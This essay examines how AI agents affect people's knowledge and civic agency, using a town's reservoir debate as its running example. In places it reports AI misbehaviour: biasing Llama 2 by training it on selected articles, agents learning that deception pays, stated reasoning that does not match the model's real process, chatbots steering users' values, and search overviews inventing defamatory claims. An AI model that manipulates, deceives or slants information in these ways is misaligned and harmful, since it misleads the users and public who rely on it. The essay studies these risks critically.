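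Waight and colleagues think this influence has been mostly unintentional so far, and China's government can't decide what a chatbot tells a particular resident on a given day, so this is not a clear case of domination. But the researchers warn that a chatbot can "launder" a government's message by presenting it without its source, and that governments now have a reason to do this deliberately. A company could pass on the message without meaning to mislead anyone.

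Something similar could happen in the town. Few people write about its water supply, so a construction firm that published dozens of free articles in favour of the reservoir could supply much of what agents find. Crude attempts may fail. Guillaud reports that when the business professor Ethan Mollick made a web page telling agents why to recommend his book, the newest models did not recommend it and flagged the page as an apparent attempt at manipulation. But an ordinary-looking article has far fewer signs of manipulation for a model to detect.

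### Changing whom an agent serves

Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build "agent advocates", which would act only for their users. They contrast these with "platform agents", which serve the company that controls them. An advocate would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see and control what it did. It could gather posts from several social networks into one feed, or warn her when a website was tracking her.

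They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that starts by serving users may later stop doing so. They still call advocates with suitable safeguards a Pareto improvement, meaning some people would be better off and nobody worse off. This seems too strong, because they also concede that advocates might embolden people with malicious aims.

Another approach is to make disloyalty illegal. Lawyers, for example, have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in their clients' interests. A 2026 report by Sally Hubbard, presented in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, proposes applying such duties to AI agents that do the work of human agents. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) propose judging agents both by what they can do and by their "agentiality", meaning how far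 they are authorised and able to represent the user.

A fiduciary duty would address domination directly, because the company would have to answer to a court for how it used its power. But the resident would have to discover that her summary had left out the grant, and then show that the omission was disloyal rather than careless. Loyalty is also harder to define for information than for money. If she enjoys articles that agree with her, it is unclear whether a loyal agent should find her more of them or articles that disagree.

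Interoperability, which lets rival products work with the same system, makes switching easier. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires it of the largest platforms. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to other companies' assistants. These include the microphone, the camera, the contents of the screen and control of other apps (The Hacker News, *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen*, 2026). Google may require certification for five of the features, and must deliver most of the changes by August 2027. It must also start sharing anonymised search data with rivals in January 2027 (Pala, *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*, 2026).

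MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Google objected that the order could weaken privacy and security. Apple, which decided not to launch its new Siri in the EU with iOS 27, says the law would give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for a blanket exemption. Users must still consent before an assistant can use these features. Even so, the companies have a point, since every assistant a user gives access to is another party that could misuse what it sees.

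The order would make it easier for her to switch agents, because a new agent could read her email and calendar. But the 11 features do not include a way to transfer what her old agent had inferred about her, and the Autorité separately recommends making such data portable. The order also would not help her notice a slanted summary, and her new agent's company might also have unaccountable power over her knowledge.

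Open models reduce that power more directly. If the resident's agent runs on a model stored on her own computer, its maker can't quietly change that model before Friday. Kapoor and colleagues think open models are probably essential for this reason, and want democracies to fund public ones. They expect that for some time the best agents will need more computing power than a home device has, so they also want governments to make computing affordable. Smaller companies could build on closed models instead, but *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* warns that the models' owners could later make access worse.

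Owning a copy of a model doesn't give someone control over what it learned. Because Llama 2 was an open model, Waight and colleagues could make it more favourable to China's government by training it on a few thousand articles. Someone also has to choose the training data for a public model. If a government chose it without independent oversight, it could gain the kind of power that the public model was meant to take from companies.

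### Good for the user, bad for the town

Even if all these remedies succeed, and every agent serves its user well without interference from any company, the town could still end up worse off. Suppose the council decides on a Friday to restrict water use from Monday. An agent reads the minutes and advises its user to fill her garden tank over the weekend. One household storing 1,000 litres makes little difference, but if 5,000 households do so on their agents' advice, they take five million litres from the supply just as the council is trying to save it.

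Information can cause the same problem. If every loyal agent sent the council only the facts that favour its user, councillors would receive thousands of accurate but one-sided letters. A loyal agent might also give its user only news that fits her opinions, because she asked for it. Von Thun warns that agents tailored to people's prejudices could increase polarisation.

Reisman and Whitt recognise that agents must serve communities as well as individuals, but argue that no developer can build in the right balance. They think it must emerge as faithful agents negotiate for different people and groups. The budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since agents gained influence when their owners told them to cooperate less. Kapoor and colleagues suggest clearinghouses, independent services that would check dealings between agents for fraud and for harm to outsiders.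 A clearinghouse might catch two agents colluding over a price, but it would have no dealings between agents to check when 5,000 households fill their tanks.

Human professions deal with this by limiting loyalty. A lawyer must serve her client but may not knowingly mislead the court. Similar rules could forbid an agent from sending the council false claims, or require it to tell its user when many others are about to do the same thing. The town would also need a way to hold accountable whoever writes those rules and can change them.

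## If such agents are built, how can they leave people in charge?

Rules against misleading the council would limit what a resident's agent may do for her, but they don't cover what a good agent should do or what a town needs to have in place around it. Marchal and colleagues offer one of the most detailed answers so far. They want agents that deserve trust, serve people's goals concerning knowledge, and work within technical systems and institutions that let others check them. Nobody has built the whole system they propose, and several parts depend on unfinished research.

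### An agent that deserves trust

The first requirement is competence. Marchal and colleagues want agreed minimum standards for each field before companies deploy agents widely, with experts supervising the tests. In fields without provable answers, an agent would have to distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse. An agent reporting on the reservoir, for example, would present the measured leakage as a fact and longer droughts as a forecast. It should also explain why people disagree, and recognise when scientists have reached a firm consensus even if a small, vocal minority disputes it.

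Facts also go out of date. Most accuracy tests use a fixed set of questions, so they can't show whether an agent keeps up. If the council mends the old district's pipes in April, the agent should drop the old leakage figure and revise anything it inferred from that figure, such as how much water further repairs would save. Marchal and colleagues also want to test whether an agent can judge the reliability of other agents. Existing tests mostly check whether a cited source supports a claim, not whether the agent can examine the whole chain through which the claim reached it.

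The next requirement is falsifiability: a claim must be specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong. If asked, an agent would list its evidence and tools, explain how it chose its sources and how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and state what would overturn its conclusion. Suppose the resident's agent says that repairs will save enough water unless the newer districts leak much less than the old one. She, or a hydrologist she trusts, then knows to ask the council for leakage measurements from the newer districts.

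This only works if the agent's account of its reasoning is true. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out is often plausible but different from how it reached its answer. Researchers who study the computations inside models may one day check such accounts, though their methods may not work on the largest models. For now, an audit trail is more useful for the parts an outsider can verify, such as quotations and sums, than for the agent's explanation of why it preferred one source to another.

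Marchal and colleagues also want agents to behave in ways we would call virtuous in a person: to avoid false statements, admit the limits of their knowledge and revise their conclusions. Marchal and colleagues define these virtues by behaviour, so an agent needn't have an honest character. Current models are often overconfident, and they don't look for evidence against their own conclusions unless trained or instructed to. A model that interacts with other agents might even learn that deception works. Marchal and colleagues suggest that training could penalise an agent for reaching its goal by misleading a person or another agent, so that winning a forum argument with a misquoted figure would count as a failure.

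### Records and protected collections

Provenance is a verifiable record of who or what made a piece of content, and from which sources. Existing tools such as the SynthID watermark mainly show whether AI generated something, which reveals little about whether it is reliable. An honest photographer might use AI to remove a distracting background, and someone can deceive people with a genuine photograph by presenting it in a false context.

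Marchal and colleagues therefore want records that show who made something, why, and on whose authority. Each agent would carry a credential, a cryptographically secure identity marker that might name its owner or developer, its model version and its main training data. Each document would carry a chain of digital signatures that would reveal later tampering. When one agent questioned another, both would log the question, its purpose, the answer and the sources used. If two agents disagreed, another agent could examine their logs. Credentials could also restrict each agent to the tools its task requires, so that it would have to ask a person for anything more.

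The proposal also includes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material vetted by people. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them. The town's library could keep the council's original reports where no agent can alter them. Agents that had been reading one another's posts could then return to evidence that none of them wrote, which would weaken the feedback loops that amplify shared errors.

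But someone has to decide what the library keeps. If it includes engineers' reports but excludes residents' records of low water pressure, agents may treat the residents' knowledge as less reliable. Marchal and colleagues want communities to have a say in how AI systems use and represent their knowledge. They also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before an agent can work on its own in fields such as medicine and law.

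### Following the leakage figure

Suppose the town adopts all of this. The engineer signs the leakage report, and the library stores it. A news agent again leaves out the district and the month, but now its credential identifies the company that runs it, and its article links to the report. Another agent quotes the article on the forum and links to it.

Every signature is valid, but the claim is now false. If the resident's agent checked only the signatures, it would give her the same wrong figure as before, along with a record that makes it look trustworthy.

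A better agent would follow the links to the report, compare the wording, and notice what the article left out. It would also see that the article and the forum post share one source, and count them as one piece of evidence. It could then report in her Friday summary that one old district lost a third of its water in a dry month, that nobody has measured the rest, and that measurements elsewhere would show whether repairs could save enough. A visual marker could distinguish the measurement from the forecasts around it. If the news company corrected its article, the links would help other agents find and correct their copies.

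The system would still miss an error from a faulty meter, because every record would be in order and every summary would match the engineer's report. Marchal and colleagues concede that provenance can show who made something but can't guarantee that the maker is trustworthy.

Missing records are another problem. If each document independently had an 80% chance of carrying a usable record, a chain of a report, an article and a forum post would be complete only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Marchal and colleagues say that C2PA, a leading standard for signed provenance records, is spreading but far from universal. They also warn that people could use a missing record to cast doubt on genuine content. A retired plumber who measures his own water pressure and posts the result without a signed record might look less believable than a construction firm's agent whose posts carry one.

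### Scoring support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure how chatbot assistants treat the people using them, which credentials and signatures don't show. It defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment, and covers six behaviours that seem to support it.

For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users. The researchers used automated checks to narrow these down to 500 varied messages, which they sent to 25 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. In the learning test, for example, an assistant lost seven points for giving the complete answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

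| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an unusual value that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2 |
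| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0 |

No company's models did well on everything. Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%, because they tended to steer users away from unusual values, such as a fondness for palindromes. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation, at 51%, but the worst at leaving important decisions to the user, at 18%.

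Newer models weren't consistently better either. Twelve older models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions, while four of the latest scored between 62% and 81%. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for its Claude 4 models. The older scores show that developers already knew how to produce this behaviour, so the decline probably reflects a change in training or priorities.

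To check the automated marking, the researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The automated marks therefore weren't arbitrary, but people disagreed a good deal about which replies support agency.

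Some of that disagreement is about values. A user who knows what she left out may prefer a quick answer rather than a clarifying question, and someone who wants an AI companion may find a refusal patronising. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and discourage developers from using the scores as targets. They also point out that their test covers single messages, all in English and written by a machine. It didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions afterwards. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

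One Claude 3.5 model scored 67% on clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a word limit.

The most important gap for the resident is that none of the six behaviours concerns what an assistant leaves out of a summary. An agent could score 100% and still leave the government grant for pipe repairs out of its summary every Friday. RAND's proposed agency audits, which would look at models in use, are more likely to find that kind of fault.

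### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. If a campaign's agent tricks thousands of residents into supporting the reservoir, each may lose only a little through a higher water bill, and it isn't clear whether a badly informed public decision would count as significant harm.

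The Act also requires disclosure. Companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. As adopted, the Act set these duties to begin in August 2026. A news agent working without an editor would need to label its article about the pipes, but a newspaper whose editor checked the same article would not.

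Labeling text respects people's right to know what they are reading, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that labels may not weaken the text's influence.

The Act also does little for someone who wants to sue. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich noted that the parts of the Act already in force only let an injured party complain to the responsible authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and the court decided it under German law on the reputation of businesses.

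Two connected publishing companies had complained about searches that combined a business name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview answered yes, and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with other firms, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. The publishers complained in early February, and Google asked them for more information three weeks later. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

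German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation to it. The Munich court decided that an overview is different because it is Google's own statement. Google's AI had organised the material in its own way and made claims that appeared in none of the sources, and only Google could influence the algorithms. The court added that people need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they don't need overviews.

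Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. The overview read as a complete answer and gave no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check. The overview would also be much less useful if they had to open every link. The court's view of how people read is sensible, given how few say they usually click through from a chatbot to the original news story.

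The court also said that Google could check an overview by comparing it with its source pages, as the better agent did with the engineer's report. The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to build that comparison into their products. It also fills a gap in accountability, because the publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). It said it would appeal but later settled (Search Engine Journal, 2026, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*). In September, a court in Aachen followed the reasoning in the Munich case after Google's AI Mode attributed another man's criminal case to a doctor. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos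 el Modo IA de Google* reports that the doctor's name did not appear in the news articles Google linked to. The Aachen court issued its order without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that also held companies responsible for what their AI produces, and argues that German courts are converging. That goes too far, because a Berlin court took the opposite view in June. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026), the Berlin court treated AI overviews as another kind of search result, for which Google has only limited liability. But the Berlin overview accurately repeated what other websites said, while those in Munich and Aachen invented connections, according to Search Engine Journal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may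 clarify part of this, since the Hamm court allowed an appeal in a related case about unfair competition.

Even if the Munich view prevails, it mainly protects people and businesses from false statements about themselves. The resident could not use it to complain about the leakage figure, which isn't about her, or about the missing grant, since leaving it out isn't a false statement about anyone. She would benefit only indirectly, if the threat of lawsuits made companies check all their summaries more carefully.

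Outside researchers may do more for readers like her. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* describes a study by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that got access to some of Google's search data under the EU's Digital Services Act. In July the group ran nearly 4,500 searches about three German state elections. Questions about parties and candidates produced an overview 40% to 50% of the time, while questions about opinion polls never did. Almost half the links led to fewer than ten sources, and the overviews often described candidates' positions favourably. Google replied that its AI search features show high-quality information from a wide range of sources.

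No single voter could have noticed these patterns. But AlgorithmWatch couldn't find out how Google decides when to show an overview, because the company doesn't say. Auditing personal agents would be harder, since each user receives a different summary.

### Where the aims conflict

Even a company that wants to build a good agent has to make trade-offs, because an agent that encourages independent thought will sometimes seem unhelpful. If the resident asks for a letter to the council, she may not want to hear the other side's best argument first. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask what she thinks of a draft's structure before finishing it, if she wants that kind of help. They acknowledge that companies that profit from keeping users may avoid anything that annoys them.

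One of their suggestions is a market in which people choose how much their agents challenge them, with clear labels and independent tests. This choice could be better evidence of what the resident wants than her rating of a summary at the end of a tiring day. She might choose one agent that questions her about public decisions, as Koralus recommends, and another that just books her train. But the people who would benefit most from being challenged may be the least likely to choose it.

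Explanations can also overwhelm people. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which users either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more simply because it provided one. Attaching ten pages of reasoning to every Friday summary could therefore make the resident less careful. Marchal and colleagues suggest a short answer that she can expand to see the evidence and then the reasoning. She doesn't have to read it all herself. If a reporter or a retired engineer finds a mistake in the reasoning behind one summary, everyone who received the same claim can benefit, as long as they can compare summaries.

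Tracing claims to their authors can threaten privacy. If every forum post carried its author's identity and the agent's authorisation, the council could list everyone who opposed the reservoir. Marchal and colleagues warn that provenance records could enable surveillance, and they want designs that fit the context and protect individual rights. A town could issue credentials showing only that an agent acts for a local household, which would let the forum limit each household to one agent without publishing names. But the issuer might still be able to identify people, and it would be harder to trace someone who spread lies. A company that publishes articles about its own construction project has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a resident criticising her council.

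What one person wants can also conflict with what is good for shared knowledge. Marchal and colleagues consider someone who wants to explore flat-Earth theory. A thorough, non-judgmental account would satisfy his curiosity but might lend the theory credibility. They propose that all agents refuse some requests, such as those that would incite violence or create an immediate risk to public health. For other requests, agents would add relevant context and leave the user in control. An agent asked whether the council is faking the drought would explain the theory, show the reservoir readings and let the user keep exploring.

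That seems right for a private conversation. But if the same user tells his agent to post forty versions of the theory under different names, he is also changing what his neighbours seem to believe, so stricter rules are easier to justify.

People also disagree about what shared knowledge should look like. Some want a common body of well-tested facts, even if that requires central moderation, while others care more about including kinds of knowledge that experts have ignored. Marchal and colleagues don't settle this, but suggest that people could at least agree on a procedure, so that the systems are transparent, accountable, open to revision and not controlled by a single owner.

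### What design can secure

Of the five conditions for depending on an agent without losing agency or autonomy, the ability to check is the one design can improve most. Links to originals, protected collections and a usable audit trail would let the resident, or someone she trusts, trace the leakage figure back to the engineer. Most residents will rarely use these tools, so the town also needs a few people with the time and skill to use them.

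Developers can also help keep her reasons undistorted by training agents to correct false claims and admit uncertainty, and by testing whether an agent steers people away from their own values. Testing for a slanted selection of true facts is harder, because testers need to know what a fair summary would have included, and even experts on the town's water might disagree about that.

An agent can make itself easier to leave by letting the resident export her history and preferences in a form that a rival can read. But it can't ensure that she still knows how to follow a council paper, or that she has an alternative to switch to. Whether she has real options depends even more on conditions outside the agent. Audit trails don't fund local reporting, and a protected collection of council reports is useful only if people keep writing honest ones.

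The condition about unaccountable power is the hardest to meet through design, because the company controls the design. An open model on the resident's own computer would help, and signed logs could show when the company changed the Friday summary. But she would still need a regulator who will read the logs or a court that will hear her complaint. If the company can remove the logs in its next update without answering to anyone, she has them only as long as it chooses to provide them.

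## How does asking whether to build differ from asking how?

Suppose the council decides to allow agents on its water forum and asks a committee how best to do it. The committee considers agents that post freely, agents that must label every post and link to its sources, and agents that only summarise what residents write. It estimates how much better or worse off residents would be after a year than they were when only people posted, and scores the options −5, −3 and −1. It recommends the agents that only summarise. This correctly answers the council's question, but the town would have been better off with no agents, since all three scores are negative.

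The old forum, with a score of 0, beats all three designs. The committee couldn't recommend it because asking how to build the system assumes that it will be built, so the committee could only rank the designs. Asking whether to build it adds the options of going without and of spending the money on something else. If the summarising agents scored +2, the committee's advice would look sound, even though a part-time reporter at the same price might score +4.

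The wording of the question also affects who is heard. Engineers are the obvious people to ask how an agent should link to its sources. If a resident says she would rather argue with her neighbours than with their software, her objection doesn't answer that question, and the chair of a meeting could fairly rule it off topic.

### From ELIZA to ethics statements

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can. He believed that judging a defendant or treating a patient takes wisdom and an understanding that people get from living a human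 life, so a more accurate program would not answer his objection.

Weizenbaum also opposed projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, unless they met a pressing need that nothing else could meet. One of his examples was speech recognition, which he feared governments would use to monitor telephone calls. The technology has made that kind of monitoring cheaper. It also lets people who can't use a keyboard write letters, a benefit he gave little weight. Anyone who decides early whether to build a technology has to do so without most of the evidence about its effects.

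Political theorist Langdon Winner put the distinction in terms of power. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that a community first faces a yes-or-no choice about adopting a technology, and then further choices about its features. He thought technologies have political qualities of their own. He saw some wisdom in the view that only the surrounding social and economic system matters, but thought it overlooked these qualities. He also rejected the opposite view, a naive determinism in which technology develops by its own internal logic and then shapes society. Features can matter a great deal, as when steps keep wheelchair users out of a building. But some technologies seem to require a particular form of authority however people design them. Winner's clearest case was the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command, so a country accepts that form of authority when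 it decides to have the bomb.

Agents could fall on either side of that line. An open model on the resident's own computer doesn't need a powerful company behind it, so the politics of a personal agent depend largely on its features. But a single agent that shortlists plans for thousands of councils would probably give somebody a great deal of power over those councils, however it was designed.

The field that designs computer systems for people to use, human-computer interaction, took up the question in 2011. Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, complained that researchers who studied failed systems rarely concluded that the technology had been out of place. They proposed three questions to ask about any project:

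- Would a low-tech or no-tech approach work equally well?
- Might the technology do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve?
- Does it solve a version of the problem that computers can handle, and leave the actual situation alone?

One of their examples is a proposal to map the warm and cool parts of a garden with temperature sensors, so the owner knows where to plant tomatoes. She could instead ask a neighbour who gardens, and might make a friend. Another is a handheld device for taking notes in church. The designers had studied how churchgoers already took notes, but people feared that using a computer during the service would disturb their inner stillness, and a better interface would not have solved that.

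The question about computable versions of a problem is the most awkward one for personal agents. An agent can summarize forty council documents in one page, but the resident's difficulty is that she works full-time and the council meets while she is putting her children to bed. Moving the meeting to a Saturday might increase her influence more than any summary, but no software company would propose that.

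Baumer and Silberman told their colleagues to keep building technology. They also wanted researchers to publish the designs they had abandoned and explain why, and to study what happens when people remove a technology from a place.

### Seven statements and no "no"

By the late 2010s, companies and campaigners were publishing ethical principles for AI. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined seven of these statements, from December 2015 to May 2018. The statements came from OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (a body founded by large technology companies), the police equipment maker Axon, the Center for Humane Technology, a research community working on fairness in machine learning, and the drafters of the Montreal and Toronto declarations.

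The researchers used frame analysis, a method that looks at what a text makes prominent and what it leaves out, as well as what it claims. Greene marked up the statements and developed a set of themes from them, and the other two reviewed the themes and looked for places where the statements diverged. They found seven themes:

1. The effects of AI concern everyone, and experts can measure them objectively.
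2. Experts, mainly technical and sometimes legal, should oversee it.
3. AI is coming whatever anyone does, though people's values should guide it.
4. Ethical scrutiny belongs to design, not to business decisions.
5. The way forward is to build better.
6. Consulting many stakeholders makes a project legitimate.
7. Systems should be able to explain themselves.

The themes support one another, because if AI is coming anyway, the remaining work is to design it well, and designers are the people to consult. Greene and colleagues conclude that no statement offered "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, on equality and discrimination in machine learning, came closest. It said companies should "consider not deploying" a system whose risks to rights were too high or impossible to reduce. Axon's chief executive told a newspaper it would be naive to say the police shouldn't have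 the new technologies, and Axon's ethics board had no power of veto.

Seven documents are a small sample, and another reader might code them differently. As the researchers note, the Partnership on AI did promise to oppose technologies that would violate human rights or international conventions, which is a kind of red line. The finding also doesn't hold for every statement of the period. In June 2018, just after the sample closed, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed that list in February 2025.

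### Five decisions, made by different people

The Toronto Declaration's phrase is about deploying a system, which is only one of the things a person might refuse. The question "Should we have agents on the forum?" can refer to at least five different decisions.

| Decision | What it would mean for the town | Who can usually make it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying how an agent could sway or inform voters | Researchers and their funders |
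| Build | Training the model and giving it tools | The company |
| Deploy | Offering the agent to the public | The company, within the law |
| Permit | Letting it post on the forum or shortlist plans | The council and the forum's moderators |
| Withdraw | Removing it after a year's use | Any of them, within their own sphere |

Someone can consistently answer the question of whether to build differently in different cases. A moderator can ban AI agents from a council's forum without objecting to the agent that books her train tickets. Research on how well AI persuades people is useful even to a council that wants no persuasive agents on its forum, because the council needs to know what it is keeping out.

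Refusing early prevents more than refusing late but rests on less knowledge. If nobody builds a system, the question of deploying it never comes up, but nobody learns what it would have been good for. By the time the town considers withdrawing the agent, it knows how the agent behaves, but residents may have stopped reading council papers, the newspaper may have closed, and the clerk who used to compare the proposals may have retired. Winner argued that people have the most freedom over any technology when they first introduce it, and that spending and habit soon take that freedom away.

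*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from a Stanford research centre, includes a short passage headed "When not to build". Foundation models are large models that developers adapt for many purposes, and most of today's agents run on them. The passage begins with the point that technology, unlike gravity, depends on what people choose to make. It adds that the choice need not be all or nothing, since a researcher who declines to make a model larger may instead work on making it cheaper to run or easier to understand.

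The passage borrows two principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guidelines for research on human subjects. Beneficence is a reason to reconsider a system that might do more harm than good, or no good at all. Respect for persons lets a community turn down a system even if it works well. People may prefer an existing arrangement because it involves human contact or because they can understand it, and they exercise their autonomy by choosing it. The town could therefore keep its slow, badly attended meetings even if an agent would produce a better water plan.

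### Beginning before the design

*Ask before you Build* (Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a procedure, called Radical Questioning, for asking whether to build before anyone has a design to defend. A team defines the social problem and asks who gained from defining it that way. It identifies the people with a stake, learns how they differ over what words such as "justice" and "consent" mean, sets out the ethical concerns, and keeps taking feedback. This process may lead the team to end the project.

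They developed it on their own project to detect human trafficking from online escort advertisements. Through the questions, they saw that their plan assumed advertisements were reliable signs of trafficking and that survivors wanted detection. Some survivors feared the criminal justice system more than their traffickers, and false alarms could bring the police to sex workers who had not been coerced. The team dropped detection and turned to a tool that helps survivors keep and manage evidence, overseen by an advisory board that includes survivors.

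This is one case, and the report that it worked comes from the people who invented the method. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure includes no guidance on what to do with the answers, that earning people's trust takes a long time, and that a team unwilling to change its plans can go through all five steps for show. A company under pressure from investors and a launch date could easily do that.

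In *Search and Society*, Bhaskar Mitra (2024), then a researcher at Microsoft, argues that researchers who work on search engines and other information systems wait for a technology to appear and then try to reduce its harms, by making rankings fairer or systems more transparent. He wants them to start by saying what kind of society they hope for, then work out what would have to change to reach it, and only then decide what to build. Some existing systems might turn out to need dismantling, and making them fairer would waste effort or even do harm.

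He also ranks the interests at stake, putting society's needs before those of readers and publishers, and the needs of a system's owners last. He thinks commercial practice nearly reverses this order. One of his ideas is a search page where people looking for the same thing could talk to one another and add context to the results. In the town, a search for "reservoir" might then bring up the engineer's report with a note from a resident of the old district saying that the measurements came from her street. This is quite different from a private summary, and someone asking how to improve the summary would be unlikely to think of it.

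People disagree about what kind of society they want. Mitra says his field should make room for many visions and work them out with other disciplines, activists and artists. But the political traditions he draws on, including feminist, decolonial, anti-capitalist and abolitionist thought, all come from one side of politics, and many residents would not find the society they want in any of them. Starting with the desired society raises this disagreement earlier and more honestly, but does not settle it.

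### Can anyone answer one question without the other?

The committee had to score the three designs before it could see that having no agents was better than any of them. Whether a system is acceptable depends on how people would build it, so rejecting it before anyone has thought about the design may mean rejecting only a bad version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* likewise treats asking when not to build as also asking under what conditions one should build and what principles should govern the work. Even Mitchell and colleagues, who argue in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, object to a degree of independence from people, and that degree is a design choice.

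The reply is correct about most cases, and the trafficking project supports it, since asking whether to build led the team to build something else. A person does need to know about designs to decide whether to build, but finding the best design doesn't settle the question, because the committee still has to compare −1 with 0.

Some objections also apply however the system is designed, such as Weizenbaum's objection to a computer judge or a resident's wish to be heard by her neighbours. The participant in the budget experiment who felt she had "no agency" was not asking for a more accurate representative. For such objections, further design work only delays the answer to whether the system should be built, and makes that answer harder to act on.

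Setting conditions in advance is a sensible way to address both questions together. The council could resolve to admit agents if every post links to its source and an independent tester has access, and otherwise to refuse them. The conditions answer the question of how to build, while the commitment to refuse keeps open the question of whether to build. Without that commitment, the council could admit agents even if the conditions weren't met.

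### "Someone will build it anyway"

None of this matters if agents will be built whatever anyone decides, and there is some reason to think they will be. Suppose ten companies can each build a certain agent, and each is 90% likely to refuse, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the agent will probably be built even though each company is very likely to refuse. Goldstein and Salib pointed out that imitation is also getting cheaper, which increases the number of companies that could build it.

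The calculation holds only if the companies decide separately. A law or an agreement links their decisions and changes the odds considerably. Belief in inevitability instead makes building more likely, because a company that expects its rivals to build has a reason to build first, and its rivals have the same reason once they see it start. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes how one company that builds an ethically dubious model makes it harder for the others to hold back. It concludes that refusal has to be collective as well as individual, and notes that AI lacks much of what medicine has for this purpose, such as a widely accepted oath and a regulator that approves products.

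Anthropic's conduct in 2026 illustrates the pressure. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate its speed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Neither man was proposing to stop, but they would have had no reason to write or endorse such an essay if they thought nobody could control the pace.

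Past examples of restraint are mostly imperfect. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly kept a large programme going. Still, most countries have no such weapons, and few people conclude that their own government should have built some because another did. Agents would be harder to ban, because they are useful every day and much easier to copy.

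There is also a moral reply. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* argues that even if someone else would build a bad system, it matters whether one builds it oneself, because people have reason not to make what they can't endorse. This reply concerns the builder's integrity, and it doesn't help a resident who gets the bad system from another supplier.

The claim that AI agents are inevitable is strongest for research and building, and much weaker for permitting their use. Personal agents already exist, and someone will almost certainly keep making them. But an agent's existence in California doesn't oblige a council to let it shortlist water plans or a forum to let it post, although moderators may struggle to detect agents that pretend to be people. Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", and it is most effective when people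 don't specify what is supposed to be inevitable.

### Why people give up on AI systems

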